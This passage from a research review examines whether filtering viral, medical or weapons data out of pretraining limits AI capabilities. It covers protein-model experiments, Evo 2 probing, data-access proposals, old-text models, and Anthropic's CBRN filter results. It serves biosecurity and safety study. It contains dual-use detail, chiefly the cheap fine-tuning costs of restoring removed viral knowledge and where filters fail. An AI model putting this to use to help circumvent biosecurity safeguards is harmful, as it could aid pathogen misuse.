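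All the scaling results measure how well a model predicts the next token without a chance to reason first. Medical papers are full of drug names, gene names and doses that nobody could work out from other subjects. Someone who understood fluids and chemistry but had never heard of medicine might reason that a blocked artery needs something that dissolves the blockage or stops it growing. But they would never come up with the word "warfarin", so they would score worse on text prediction every time a paper mentioned it. A model's deficit on this measure could therefore grow even while the model gets better at the reasoning that worries critics of filtering.

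The models were also too small to show such reasoning even if filtering had left it intact. They had no training in reasoning at length, and even the unfiltered ones knew only the basics of medicine. If only much more capable models can work things out from neighbouring subjects, that ability wouldn't appear in a trend from 61 million to 5 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford themselves suggest that the trend might be U-shaped, with filtering becoming more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. Very capable models might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that a filter misses, or from material that a search tool retrieves. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters, a size that the most capable models passed years ago.

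Reasoning still needs something to start from. A model that thinks a cold is a kind of weather will probably not reach the right treatment by thinking longer. At most, it could notice that its beliefs are inconsistent and look for help. So long reasoning should matter most where the remaining subjects imply the missing one, as biology implies some of human physiology, and least where the missing facts are arbitrary. The same division held for small models, but the boundary has moved by an amount that nobody has measured.

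Rathi and Radford think filtering would still be useful even if large models can work out what a filter removed. A model that has to derive virology step by step does so in writing, which gives a monitoring program far more text to check than a short answer from memory. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of GRAM makes a similar point about models that learn a subject from long documents in the prompt. The developer can inspect those documents, and the user has to supply them and pay for the computation each time. Neither kind of monitoring works for an open-weight model, whose user could also fine-tune it on the answers it derived.

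A direct test would compare two reasoning models that differ only in whether their training data included medicine. The experimenters would first sort medical questions into those a model could in principle answer from biology and chemistry and those that depend on arbitrary facts, then vary how long the models may think. If extra thinking narrowed the gap between the models only on the first kind, filtering would still limit performance on the second. If it narrowed the gap on neither, critics would lose their best remaining argument about medicine. Testing a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters can't establish either result.

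## Viral proteins removed from biological models

Proteins are a fairer test of generalisation than text because they have no special vocabulary. A language model can't predict the word "warfarin" if it has never seen it, however much it has learned about blood. But viral proteins are made of the same twenty amino acids as the proteins of mushrooms and people, and they fold according to the same physics. If a model can work out a missing subject from related material in any field, it should be able to do so with viral proteins.

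### What a protein model predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. Biologists write it as a string of letters, one per amino acid. Meta trained ESM-2, a family of protein language models, by hiding 15% of the letters in each string and having the model predict them from the rest. The training data doesn't include descriptions of what the proteins do. But evolution tends to eliminate proteins that work badly, so the strings contain indirect evidence about which amino acids a protein needs and where.

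The same predictions can be used to estimate the effect of a mutation. A researcher hides one position and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the mutant and the original amino acid:

score = log P(mutant) − log P(original)

If the original gets 60% and the mutant 0.6%, the score is −4.6, which suggests that the mutation damages the protein.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological models will still need large datasets, which makes the data an obvious thing to control. The developers of two open-weight models left out viral data to make it harder to design a dangerous virus with them. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Evo 2, which predicts DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus).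 *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models did poorly on tests involving the missing viruses.

Neither release shows how the effect of filtering changes with model size, or how hard the filtering is to undo. To find out, Maiwald and colleagues from Oxford University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained 23 protein models from scratch.

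### Four filters, each inside the next

The researchers used the ESM-2 design and a public collection of about 50 million protein sequences. The collection records which organism each protein comes from, so they could identify viral proteins by label, without a classifier. They made four datasets with progressively broader filters, each removing everything the narrower ones did.

| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
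|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The relatives in the last row are proteins from cells that match a viral protein in at least 30% of their amino acids over most of their length. They exist partly because viruses pick up genes from their hosts and leave some of their own behind. They outnumber the viral proteins by more than four to one. They correspond to the French sentences on English pages, because a filter that relies on the label "virus" misses all of them.

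The models had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million or 3 billion parameters. For each size, the researchers trained one model on the full data and one on each filtered dataset, but they skipped the two narrowest filters at 3 billion. Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens (here, amino acids), so unlike in the medical-text study, models trained on the same dataset differed only in size.

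The researchers gave the models three tasks. The first was the training task, predicting hidden amino acids, on proteins they had held back. In the second, the models ranked mutations from harmful to harmless. The researchers calculated the correlation between this ranking and laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, and averaged it over 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins and 186 on others. The third task was to predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch once it has folded.

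### How much a larger model made up for

The table compares filtered models with unfiltered ones of the same size. The middle columns, converted from the paper's error scores, show how much less probability the filtered model typically gave to the correct amino acid in a viral protein.

| Parameters | Drop in probability, viruses removed | Drop in probability, relatives removed too | Change in mutation correlation, viruses removed |
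|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | under 1% | under 1% | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 2% | 2% | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 7% | 8% | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 12% | 15% | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 16% | 23% | −0.124 |

Filtering had almost no effect on the smallest models, which were bad at viral proteins even without it, but the effect grew with each increase in model size. On non-viral proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models performed about the same at every size.

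The mutation task measures generalisation most directly. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for the model trained without viruses. On non-viral proteins, the filtered model achieved 99% of the unfiltered model's improvement. Increasing model size therefore improved performance on viruses absent from the training data, but most of the benefit depended on including them. The 36% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%, and Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once.

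Even the 36% may not all be generalisation in the sense critics of filtering mean, because it comes from the filter that left in the relatives, proteins that merely resemble viral ones. Removing these as well made no measurable difference to amino-acid prediction in the two smallest models, but it increased the 3-billion-parameter model's loss by about half. Larger models evidently learned more about viruses from the relatives. A developer can remove those too, and Maiwald and colleagues found that doing so hardly affected predictions for other proteins.

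### What carried over from other proteins

Knowledge of how proteins fold carried over well to viral proteins. On the third task, removing viruses lowered precision on viral proteins by only 2.8 percentage points at the largest size. The mutation results are consistent with this. Some laboratory measurements record stability, meaning whether a mutated protein stays folded, and others record fitness, meaning how well the protein or the virus still functions. Filtering hurt predictions of fitness more than predictions of stability. This makes sense if stability depends mainly on physics that all proteins share, while fitness depends on what a particular virus has to do inside its host. But only six of the viral measurement sets concern stability, so the comparison is weak.

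The models carried over less of what they learned from one kind of virus to another. The 650-million-parameter models trained on all but certain virus families did worse mainly on the missing families. By contrast, CLIP coped better with a missing drawing style if it had seen similar ones.

The most awkward result for advocates of filtering is that fine-tuning on non-viral proteins alone restored some of a filtered model's performance on viral ones. The researchers took the version of the largest model trained without viruses or their relatives and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. On a second collection of viral measurements, the same fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap. No filter on viral data could prevent this,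 because the fine-tuning used nothing that the filter would remove. In the 6.9-billion-parameter text experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores.

However, the unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed 0.091 ahead of the filtered one. The fine-tuning probably taught both models how to judge mutations in general. It made the filtered model more useful on viruses without teaching it what the filtering had removed.

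### One family accounts for most of the loss

The losses were very uneven across viral families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, make up about 3% of the removed viral sequences but account for roughly 77% of the largest model's loss in predicting amino acids, counting only families with at least 20 test proteins. The correlation fell by 0.34 on the six sets of mutation measurements that concern retroviral proteins, and by about 0.07 on average on the other 25.

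Maiwald and colleagues attribute this to how well the unfiltered models predicted retroviral proteins. The largest one typically gave the correct amino acid in a retroviral protein a probability of about 35%, compared with 19% for its next-best virus family and 5% for random guessing. Filtering can only remove knowledge that the unfiltered model had, and virus families with better starting scores tended to show larger losses. This doesn't explain why the unfiltered models were so good at retroviruses.

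The same reasoning applies to families where filtering hardly changed the correlation, including two with 14 sets of mutation measurements between them. The filtered model may have worked out those viruses from other proteins. It is equally possible that the unfiltered model had never learned much about them, which is plausible because ESM-2 does worse on viral proteins than other protein models do. Filtering might lower the correlation more in a better model.

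The choice of test proteins also makes filtering look more effective than it would be for a typical virus. Viruses of bacteria and unclassified viruses make up 70% of the viral sequences but only 28% of the test. Weighting the groups by their real size would reduce the typical drop in probability at 650 million parameters from 12% to 7% or less. This average may not matter much to developers, who care more about viruses that infect people. Among those, they would most want filtering to work on the viruses that appear on official lists of dangerous pathogens, but the drop for these, excluding influenza, was only about 7%, compared with 30% for unlisted viruses.

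### Putting the viruses back

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed. On average, all of the models caught up with their unfiltered counterparts at predicting both amino acids and the effects of mutations. At 4 dollars per processor-hour, restoring amino-acid prediction cost between 47 and 79 dollars at 3 billion parameters, about 14 or 15 dollars at 650 million, about a dollar at 150 million, and less than 15 cents for the two smallest models. Restoring mutation prediction cost less.

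The protein model's recovery seems to have been real. Some filtered medical models had caught up in predicting research papers without improving on medical questions. To check for a similar problem, the researchers gave the recovered and unfiltered protein models the same further training on measured mutations. The two then scored within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins left out of that training, although the recovered model still scored up to 0.136 lower on a few individual measurement sets.

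These prices don't include the work of finding and preparing the data. That matters less for proteins than for text about biological threats, because most of the relevant sequences are already in public databases.

The researchers suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it kept growing in proportion to the number of parameters, it would reach roughly $5,000 to $8,000 for a model a hundred times as large, which would stop a casual user but not a moderately funded group.

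Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining, whereas Maiwald and colleagues report that larger models needed more. The compute figures from Maiwald's team imply that recovery took about 0.1% of the pretraining tokens at 150 million parameters and 0.3% at 650 million. The team tested the largest model at only a few points, so its share was between 0.25% and 0.42%, and it is unclear whether the share kept rising.

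Much of the disagreement may come from the denominator, the amount of pretraining. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining, while every protein model got the same amount. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, a 4.3-fold increase, the number of fine-tuning tokens needed rose 2.3- to 4-fold. If pretraining had grown in proportion to model size, fine-tuning's share of it might have fallen here too. This argument is rough, because the loss from filtering also grew during pretraining, so more pretraining would presumably have left more to restore.

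### Evo 2 and the missing twin

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a filtered model already in public use. They measured how well it predicted the genomes of human-infecting viruses, the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and the severity of the disease that different strains of one virus caused in mice.

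The researchers first fine-tuned the model on some viruses and tested it on others they had held back. When the fine-tuning data included close relatives from the same genus, it took less than an hour on one processor for the model to predict the held-back species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. When they held back a whole genus and fine-tuned on the rest of its family, predictions improved only modestly in one case and not significantly in the other. This fits the protein results, in which a model learned little about one virus family from the others.

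Fine-tuning on viral genomes also raised the average correlation for mutation effects from 0.03 to 0.16, which is still low. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, two of the researchers and a colleague (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) call the model's predictions too modest and unreliable to be easily used in a weapon.

More surprisingly, Wei and colleagues claim that the model had some of the knowledge without any fine-tuning. They used a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a model's internal activity. The probe reached a correlation of about 0.16 on mutation effects, as high as fine-tuning had achieved, and 0.46 on disease severity. The researchers conclude that the model had probably acquired harmful knowledge in pretraining despite the filter.

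That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers fitted the probe to laboratory results from viruses, and part of what it predicts may be what it learned from them. They ran the same test on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model trained on text rather than genomes, and Evo 2 beat it by 53% on mutations and 77% on severity. Llama therefore got about two-thirds of Evo 2's score on mutations without any training in genomics. The remainder does seem to come from Evo 2's knowledge of other DNA and deserves attention, but it is much smaller than the headline figure.

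A probe can also pick up a signal when the model has learned little about viruses. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of ESM3-open clearly separates viral proteins from cellular ones, although the model trained on no viral sequences. Viral proteins stand out because they differ from the proteins the model learned from, which doesn't mean the model can predict how they behave.

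The larger problem is that nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2. Wei and colleagues instead compared the filtered model with ESM-2, which had trained on viral proteins, and found similar scores. But ESM-2 reads amino acids, not DNA, and the version they used for the probing comparison is about a tenth of the size. It is also not very good at viruses, so matching its scores doesn't show much ability. Without an unfiltered Evo 2, the experiment can't show whether the filter made no difference on this task or removed a lot of ability, of which fine-tuning restored only a fraction. It does show that related viral data quickly improves the model, so the filter alone doesn't protect it from someone who has such data.

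### Restricting the data itself

If someone needs only sequences to undo a filter, governments could try to control access to them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, proposes that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data and leave nearly everything else open.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting biological data into five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of the data and carries no restrictions. The next covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Higher levels cover data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, and the highest covers data on variants more dangerous than those found in nature. Controls range from logging who downloads the data to keeping it in secure computing facilities, where approved researchers run their programs and take away only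 checked results. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as government-funded laboratories.

The proposal assumes that a model needs data closely related to a capability to acquire it. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) states more bluntly that AI systems can only create applications based on what is in their training data. The protein experiments support a weaker version of this claim. Models learned most of what they knew about a virus family from that family's own sequences, which Maiwald and colleagues call encouraging for data controls. But the largest filtered model still achieved about a third of the improvement in judging viral mutations, and training on non-viral proteins improved it further. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework would need revision if models can generalise well enough from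 limited types of data, and note that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone.

Their proposal also covers only newly created data. The sequences used to restore the filtered protein models for under 80 dollars are already public and would remain so. Controls could therefore be most useful for measurements that laboratories have yet to make, especially those linking genes to behaviour, which are expensive to produce and hard for an outsider to replace. In a small test by Maiwald's group, however, withholding viral measurements made only a modest difference. The largest filtered model reached a correlation of 0.236 on viral proteins when its fine-tuning data included 13 sets of viral measurements, compared with 0.214 when the data included only non-viral ones. Withholding a larger or more specialised collection might have a greater effect.

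Restrictions could also slow legitimate work when it is most urgent. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, discusses how the framework would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, but people have to recognise the outbreak first, and early data sharing helps them do that.

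NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) instead proposes controlling who may use the models, with stricter checks for riskier ones. This avoids the problem of public data, since a company can keep the capable model on its own servers and choose who uses it. It doesn't restrict models that people have already downloaded. Neither approach is likely to stop a government. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, the research organisation RAND concludes that access limits may thwart individuals with few resources, but that determined and well-funded groups can get round them.

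## Knowledge worked out without the usual data: Go, old text and open mathematics

Researchers could restore the filtered protein models because other people had already collected the viral sequences. A bolder objection to filtering is that a capable enough AI system might rediscover the removed material by itself, since people had no training data on it when they first discovered it. Go, language models trained on old text, and unsolved mathematics problems all test versions of this idea.

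### Go from the rules alone

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It had first learned to imitate moves from records of human games. In October 2017 DeepMind described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, in the journal *Nature*. The developers gave it the rules but no human games, and had it play against itself.

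AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to try out 1,600 continuations and then assigns its own probabilities, π, to the moves. These are usually better than the network's first guesses, because the search has looked ahead. At the end of the game the rules determine the actual result, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

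(z − v)² − Σ π log p

with a further small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. The squared part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the sum shrinks as its first guesses come closer to the search's choices. A better network then makes the next search better.

The program began by playing at random. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it had played 4.9 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It then beat the earlier version 100 games to 0.

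DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games, which allows a rough version of the paired test. This network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. A system can therefore be better at a task even if it is worse at predicting what experts do. This is one more reason not to judge medical ability by how well a model predicts papers.

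Human games were replaceable because the rules of Go settle completely whether a move is good. A computer can apply the rules at almost no cost, so DeepMind could generate as many games as it wanted, each with a correct result attached. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals had developed over centuries. (It was oddly slow to grasp ladders, a capturing sequence that human beginners learn early.)

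AlphaGo Zero could not have rediscovered the rules of Go, so DeepMind had to supply them. In the earlier chess example, a page of rules in the prompt would not give a model the experience of a million games. AlphaGo Zero shows that a developer with enough computing power can generate that experience from the rules. Filtering out every recorded game of Go or chess would therefore do little to stop such a developer from training a model to play well.

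### Models that have read nothing recent

Language models trained only on old text are closer to the filtered chatbots that safety researchers have in mind. Their developers leave out everything written after a certain date, which removes whole sciences and technologies. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team also trained a second model of the same design on modern web text, using the same amount of computation. Talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers this second model to other researchers for controlled comparisons.

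*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about Polish models trained on text from before 1918, mentions Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models with training-data cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

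Text written after the cutoff date still got into the training data. Some old books have modern introductions or footnotes, and some modern documents carry the wrong date. Levine and colleagues screened their data with a classifier that looked for anachronistic phrases. Even so, one version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws, though it misdated two 1933 laws to 1935. One would expect such patchy knowledge from leftover data. The 13-billion-parameter version also knew something about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to serials that had started before 1913. The library's records could give the year a series began as the date of all its volumes.

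To measure the leakage, they asked five models about 1,744 historical events. The table shows how often each model added correct information beyond what the question revealed, as judged by another AI model.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | Up to 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1700–1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
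| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | Up to 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1800–1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1837–1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The smallest models showed no leakage, but this means little because they could hardly recall events from before their cutoffs either. For talkie, the gap between its recall of events before and after its cutoff suggests that the leaks were small. But a stricter count, which also required the right year, found no leakage in talkie, even though its developers had already found some by asking it questions.

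The models did not predict later events. Levine and colleagues measured the probability that talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s. Unfamiliar names and words, rather than the events themselves, may explain some of this difference, but it would be strange if a model could deduce an election result from earlier newspapers.

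Missing knowledge also explains only part of talkie's poor scores. It did about as well as its twin on language and numeracy but worse on general knowledge. The gap roughly halved when the researchers dropped questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. The quality of the text probably accounts for some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as much from the same amount of computation as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

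The wording of a test can also affect scores. Luo and colleagues took a common-sense test, removed questions that depended on modern life, and had an AI model rewrite many of the rest in the style of an earlier period. Talkie scored 51% before the rewriting and 52% after it, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Anyone who tests a filtered model using the missing subject's vocabulary may therefore mistake unfamiliarity with the words for inability to do the task.

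### Python for a model from 1930

Talkie's training data ends before digital computers existed, so Levine and colleagues tested whether it could learn to program. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions into the prompt, then gave the model problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test, with 100 attempts at each. They did the same with smaller models and with modern twins. The models trained on old text did far worse than the twins, but they improved slowly with scale.

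Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but talkie had 100 attempts, and a model that merely copied the encoder with small random changes could have produced the same answer.

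Fine-tuning brought talkie much closer to its twin. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the Hugging Face user ricdomolm reports fine-tuning talkie on 100,000 records of AI agents working through software problems. Talkie then fixed an average of 4.48% of 446 real bugs, compared with 5.75% for the web-trained twin after the same fine-tuning. The difference is about six bugs, and talkie's own total varied between 16 and 23 from run to run. These are one person's unreviewed results, and both scores are so low that the twin's was not hard to approach. Still, a model with no computing in its pretraining seems to have made up most of the difference after fine-tuning on enough examples.

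Here the model was given the missing knowledge and did not have to rediscover it. Python's use of "def" to mark the start of a function is an arbitrary convention, like the castling rule in chess, so nobody could deduce it from books printed before 1931. A fairer test of rediscovery would use ideas that followed from what people already knew. Levine and colleagues suggest the helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind the photocopier. They have not reported results on any of these. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal version in which a committee picks a past breakthrough and gives an AI system only the knowledge that preceded it.

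Leakage would ruin such a test, because a single modern footnote could reveal the answer. The developer of GPT-1900 has trained a version for physics. Its page, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, warns that the standard model, which this version was not built on, includes some text from after 1900. The supply of old text is also limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If so, nobody can yet test what a model as capable as those of 2026 would work out from old text alone.

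### Sixty-eight open problems

Researchers can instead test the strongest models on mathematical questions that nobody has answered. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) turned some of them into a test of AI models for the research organisation Epoch AI. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult from the problems still open in August 2026. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

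Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of 300 dollars and 72 hours. The models had no human help or internet access, but they could use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, one for 218 dollars and the other for 247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Including the failed attempts, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly 10,000 dollars.

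They then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it resolved three more problems. One was a question that Erdős dated to 1931, when he was 18. The problem is to find how small the largest number can be in a set of n whole numbers where no two different selections add up to the same total. Doubling produces sets such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, whose largest number is 2ⁿ⁻¹. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for large enough sets, the largest number can fall below any given fraction of 2ⁿ.

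Even with the extra money, all the attempts together produced only five solutions and cost more than 220,000 dollars. Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after 172 completed attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon". The count has since risen quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) results page lists 17 of the 68 as solved by people and AI systems between them by 29 October, many through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs.

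Companies' announcements give less information about how often models succeed. When OpenAI presented ten solved problems in August, it admitted to failures on others but did not say how many, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the original problem.

The five solutions show that a model can reach results that nobody had written down. In one respect, though, the success rate probably underestimates how well a model could work out filtered material. Mathematicians had failed to solve these problems for decades, whereas people have already found whatever a filter removes, often without much trouble. A project called First Proof is a closer match, because it used ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their research but never published. Adamczewski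 and Bloom report that in its second round, seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one of four AI systems.

In another respect, both tests were easier than recovering from a filter. The models had trained on the surrounding mathematics, and Astra could also consult hundreds of thousands of papers. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine known ideas in a new way. Such a solution is like an empty cell in the image grids whose row and column are well filled. Many of these problems belong to combinatorics. If a developer removed that whole field, the row would be empty too, and neither test shows what a model could do then.

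### What a computer can check

In Go and mathematics, unlike in most subjects, a system can try an answer and a computer can check it without information from the outside world. This suggests a division between knowledge that a system can derive and check by computation, and knowledge that depends on experiments, measurements or practice that nobody wrote down.

| What the system has to work out | What separates right answers from wrong ones | Can a computer do this alone? |
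|---|---|---|
| A good move in Go | The rules | Yes |
| A proof | The axioms and rules of logic | Yes |
| A working Python program | Running it | Yes, once someone has installed Python |
| Who was president in 1936 | Historical records | No |
| The right dose of a new drug | Trials on patients | No |
| How to keep a difficult cell culture alive | Practice in a laboratory | No |

Reasoning can still help with the lower rows by narrowing down the possibilities. By 1930 physicists knew that light makes some materials conduct electricity, the effect that xerography depends on. A model trained on text from that time might have thought of the principle and listed some suitable materials. But Chester Carlson made his first copy in 1938 on a plate coated with sulphur, and other researchers had to run experiments to establish that selenium worked far better. AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million games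 in three days. At one a day, that many experiments would take over 13,000 years. Automated laboratories would shorten this, but not to anywhere near three days.

Undocumented practice is harder still to recover, for people as well as AI. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded from written sources alone; they needed contact with people who already had a working laser.

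General relativity is a counterexample to this division. Einstein's theory of gravity is about the physical world, and measurements could have refuted it, yet he arrived at it in 1915 without doing any experiments. He could make one important check using published observations of Mercury, whose orbit astronomers had known since the nineteenth century to shift slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's equations gave the missing amount. Levine and colleagues cite Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could also find the theory. Such a model could at least test its ideas against the figure for Mercury.

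The filtered protein models are another awkward case, because they could predict some effects of viral mutations that laboratories normally have to measure. Whether knowledge originally came from an experiment therefore matters less than whether the remaining data contain enough to check a guess at it. Published measurements can be enough, much as scattered distances revealed the identity of City 50337. A developer who removes a result but leaves the measurements that would confirm it may do little to stop a model from learning it. Even a perfect check does not guarantee that a system will find the answer, as Astra's many failed attempts show. Whether a capable model could re-derive weapons knowledge therefore depends on how much of that knowledge can be checked against published work rather than only in a laboratory.

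## Weapons knowledge in Claude, and why Anthropic chose other safeguards

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried removing weapons text from training data and published a favourable result in August 2025. About five months later, one of its employees explained why the company relied on other safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The two accounts differ more in tone than in evidence.

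### The experiment of August 2025

Chen and colleagues tried six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The method that needed the least computation searched each document for names from a list. Another compared the predictions of two language models, one of them specialised in weapons text, and flagged any document that the specialised model predicted much better than the other did. The most accurate method used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to assess each document against a set of written rules.

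The researchers had no labelled documents to test these classifiers on, so they had Claude write some. The harmless documents were its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version without the usual refusals. Sonnet, given written rules, scored 0.96 on this test, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. The researchers used the smaller model because running Sonnet over all the pretraining data would have cost too much.

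They then trained pairs of medium-sized models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on the same number of filtered documents. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed this share of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing:

reduction = 1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 = 33%

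Chen and colleagues describe this in their summary as a "33% relative" reduction, which is a drop of 2.9 percentage points. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points. If that is one standard error, the true relative reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44%.

The unfiltered model had little knowledge to lose. Its score of 33.7% is about what a model would get if it knew the answers to 12% of the questions and guessed the rest. The filtered model's 30.8% corresponds to knowing about 8%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's lead over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues' two filters removed 42% and 46% of their model's lead on the full set of multiple-choice biology questions. Anthropic's result is somewhat weaker than theirs, although the test questions and the models differed.

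At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, filtering caused no significant drop in general knowledge, science, code or prose. Results in mathematics were noisy. Stricter thresholds mainly risked lowering performance in chemistry and biology.

They also tried a two-step filter that combined the small classifier with Sonnet. Its test scores suggested it would work at least as well, but the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than the unfiltered one. That increase may be chance, but the filter clearly failed. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ from the documents Claude wrote, and that written rules define harm less well than labelled examples do. So a classifier's accuracy on test documents can be a poor guide to what a model will learn from the documents the classifier lets through.

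Chen and colleagues left it to future work to find out how much of the lost knowledge fine-tuning or a well-chosen prompt would restore.

### Wei's explanation

Around January 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on the social network X why the company had decided against filtering training data for chemical and biological weapons. He granted that filtering, unlike most other safeguards, protects against both jailbreaks and the misuse of stolen parameters.

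But according to Wei, removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects, and broader filtering had mixed results. He thought more research could have improved these results, but that would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the model much less useful for science. He also expected filtering to matter less as models increasingly use tools to look things up. Anthropic had tried filtering with this in mind too, but the result did not give it enough assurance.

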